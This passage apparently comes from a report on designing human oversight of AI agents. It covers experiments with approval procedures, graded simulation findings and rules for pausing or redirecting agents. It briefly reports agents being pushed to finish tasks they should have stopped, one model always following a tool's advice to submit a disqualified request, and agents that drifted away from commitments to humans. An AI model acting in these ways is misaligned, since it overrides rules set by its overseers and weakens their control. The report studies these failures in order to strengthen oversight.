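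| Model | Task | Solved without procedure | Solved with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Asking for approval | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Deciding requests | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asking for approval | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Asking for approval | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Asking for approval | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Managing care | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
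| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | Asking and deciding | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The procedure helped three models ask for approval but did nothing for a fourth. It also lowered Gemini's average score on deciding requests by about a quarter of the full scale. Johnson and Naimi's explanation is that only a model with spare capacity can keep track of the procedure while it works. This is plausible for Qwen, but GPT-5.6-sol is a strong model and gained nothing, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

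With Qwen, a single sentence telling the agent to check that each change had been saved did better than the full procedure, raising the number of solved cases from two to four out of 20. That difference could easily be due to chance.

A more specific instruction had a larger effect. Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case should contain, based on that case's records and published standards. The model solved 17 of the 25 approval cases in one attempt, compared with 12 when they removed the facts about each case but kept their general advice on making decisions. They had refined those facts by studying failures on the same 25 cases, so the advantage might be smaller on new ones.

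The researchers also found that wording could push an agent towards completing a task it should have stopped. In some cases a tool recommended submitting a request that a rule disqualified. One model always overrode the tool and another always followed it. Telling the second model that it was allowed to override made no difference. The researchers then rewrote a passage that had urged this model to drive each case to its conclusion. Under the new wording, refusing, gathering more information and referring the case upwards also counted as finished work. The model then solved the case that had been hardest to fix. This is a small result, but a company could easily try the same change in its own standing policy.

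The samples are small, and when the researchers repeated five borderline tasks, two gave a different result. A language model plays the patients, and the agent's success can depend on whether a patient happens to consent. The experiment did not include human approval gates, so it did not test whether procedures improve human oversight. A company should test its procedure on its own tasks, and again whenever it changes the model.

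### Grading the main findings

In the table, "supported in the field" means that data from people at work point in the same direction as the simulation finding, though those people may not have overseen AI agents.

| Finding from a simulation | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second-guessing people works better than obeying them, unless the machine lacks information they have (Milli and colleagues) | Supported in the field | The car-parts trial shows a similar split, but for a forecasting tool |
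| Reviewers get worse as they handle more cases (Turan; Zhang and colleagues) | Plausible but untested at work | Anthropic's paid testers declined, but the simulated curves are assumptions |
| Delegation can trap a worker in low skill (Huang and Vishnoi) | Plausible but untested | Nobody has estimated the rates for people who supervise agents |
| Agents that rewrite their own principles drift away from commitments to humans (Chassang) | Plausible but untested | The simulation also rewarded selfish farms with growth |
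| Boards that trust AI approve flawed plans to delegate to it (Mao and colleagues) | Plausible but untested | Language models played every director |
| Voters accept a harmful rule more readily if the harm comes later (Rehm) | Plausible but untested | Language models voted, and the later harm was also less certain |
| An institution passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years (Sahoo) | Produced by the assumptions | Capacity could only fall |
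| A gate stops every unapproved high-risk request (Qin and colleagues) | Produced by the assumptions | The program blocks such requests by design, and approvals were random |

The table omits the claim that a short-sighted person's overrides spoil a far-sighted agent's work, because no published simulation seems to have tested it. A company would be unwise to remove people's power to override because of that claim.

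### Easy to stop, slower to redirect

A person needs only a reasonable suspicion that something is wrong to stop an agent, but to redirect it she has to know what it should do instead. If the agent can pause at a safe point, a short stop usually loses only some work, while a new goal affects everything the agent does afterwards.

The buyers and hiring managers were redirecting the machine by replacing its choice with their own. Their poor results on average are a reason to be careful about who may change an agent's goals, but not evidence against stop buttons. A cautious company would therefore let many people pause an agent, but hold any change to its long-term goals for several days while the responsible owner and a second person consider it. The owner should ask whoever proposes a change what they know that the agent doesn't, since the value of the buyers' overrides came from their private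 knowledge.

Limiting the number of overrides can also work for routine choices. A Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines ran a randomised experiment with 553 of its workers. Those who could freely override the algorithm's stock levels reduced inventory by 1.95 per cent but cut sales by 1.19 per cent. Those who could lower only two stock levels per machine reduced inventory by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales. Such a limit would be dangerous for emergency stops, because a reviewer who had used both refusals would have to let a third harmful payment through.

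A waiting period could help a manager with present bias, but not one who discounts the future at a constant rate. It might do harm if people resemble the voters in Rehm's fishery, who approved a delayed expulsion far more often than an immediate one. A request for a new goal should therefore describe the goal's consequences as if they would begin that day.

Repeated pauses can also amount to a change of goal. If a manager pauses the agent's clean-up of supplier records at the end of every month, the clean-up never gets done, although nobody has decided to abandon it. A company can prevent this by referring any pause longer than a few days, or a third pause of the same task, to the responsible owner.

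The obvious objection is that delay protects bad goals as well as good ones. Suppose that a mistaken change of goal costs €10,000 and that a five-day wait leads people to withdraw half of such changes. If a good change is worth €300 a day, waiting for it costs €1,500, and the rule pays for itself when more than about 23 per cent of proposed changes are mistaken. But if the agent's current goal is doing €2,000 of damage a day, waiting costs €10,000, and the threshold rises to about 67 per cent. (These figures are invented, and a company would need its own records to replace them.)

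Pausing the agent during the wait answers much of this objection. If a pause costs €500 a day in lost work, a five-day wait costs €2,500 instead of €10,000. Some agents can't stop for five days, though, because customers or patients depend on them. For these, the company can apply restrictions immediately, such as a lower payment ceiling or a ban on new suppliers, and delay only wider permissions and new aims.

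This rule needs an exception for orders that remove a protection, such as an order to stop checking invoices for fraud. Such orders look like restrictions because the agent will do less, but they should wait too. The owner also needs a way to shorten the wait in an emergency, with the agreement of a second person who does not share her deadline.
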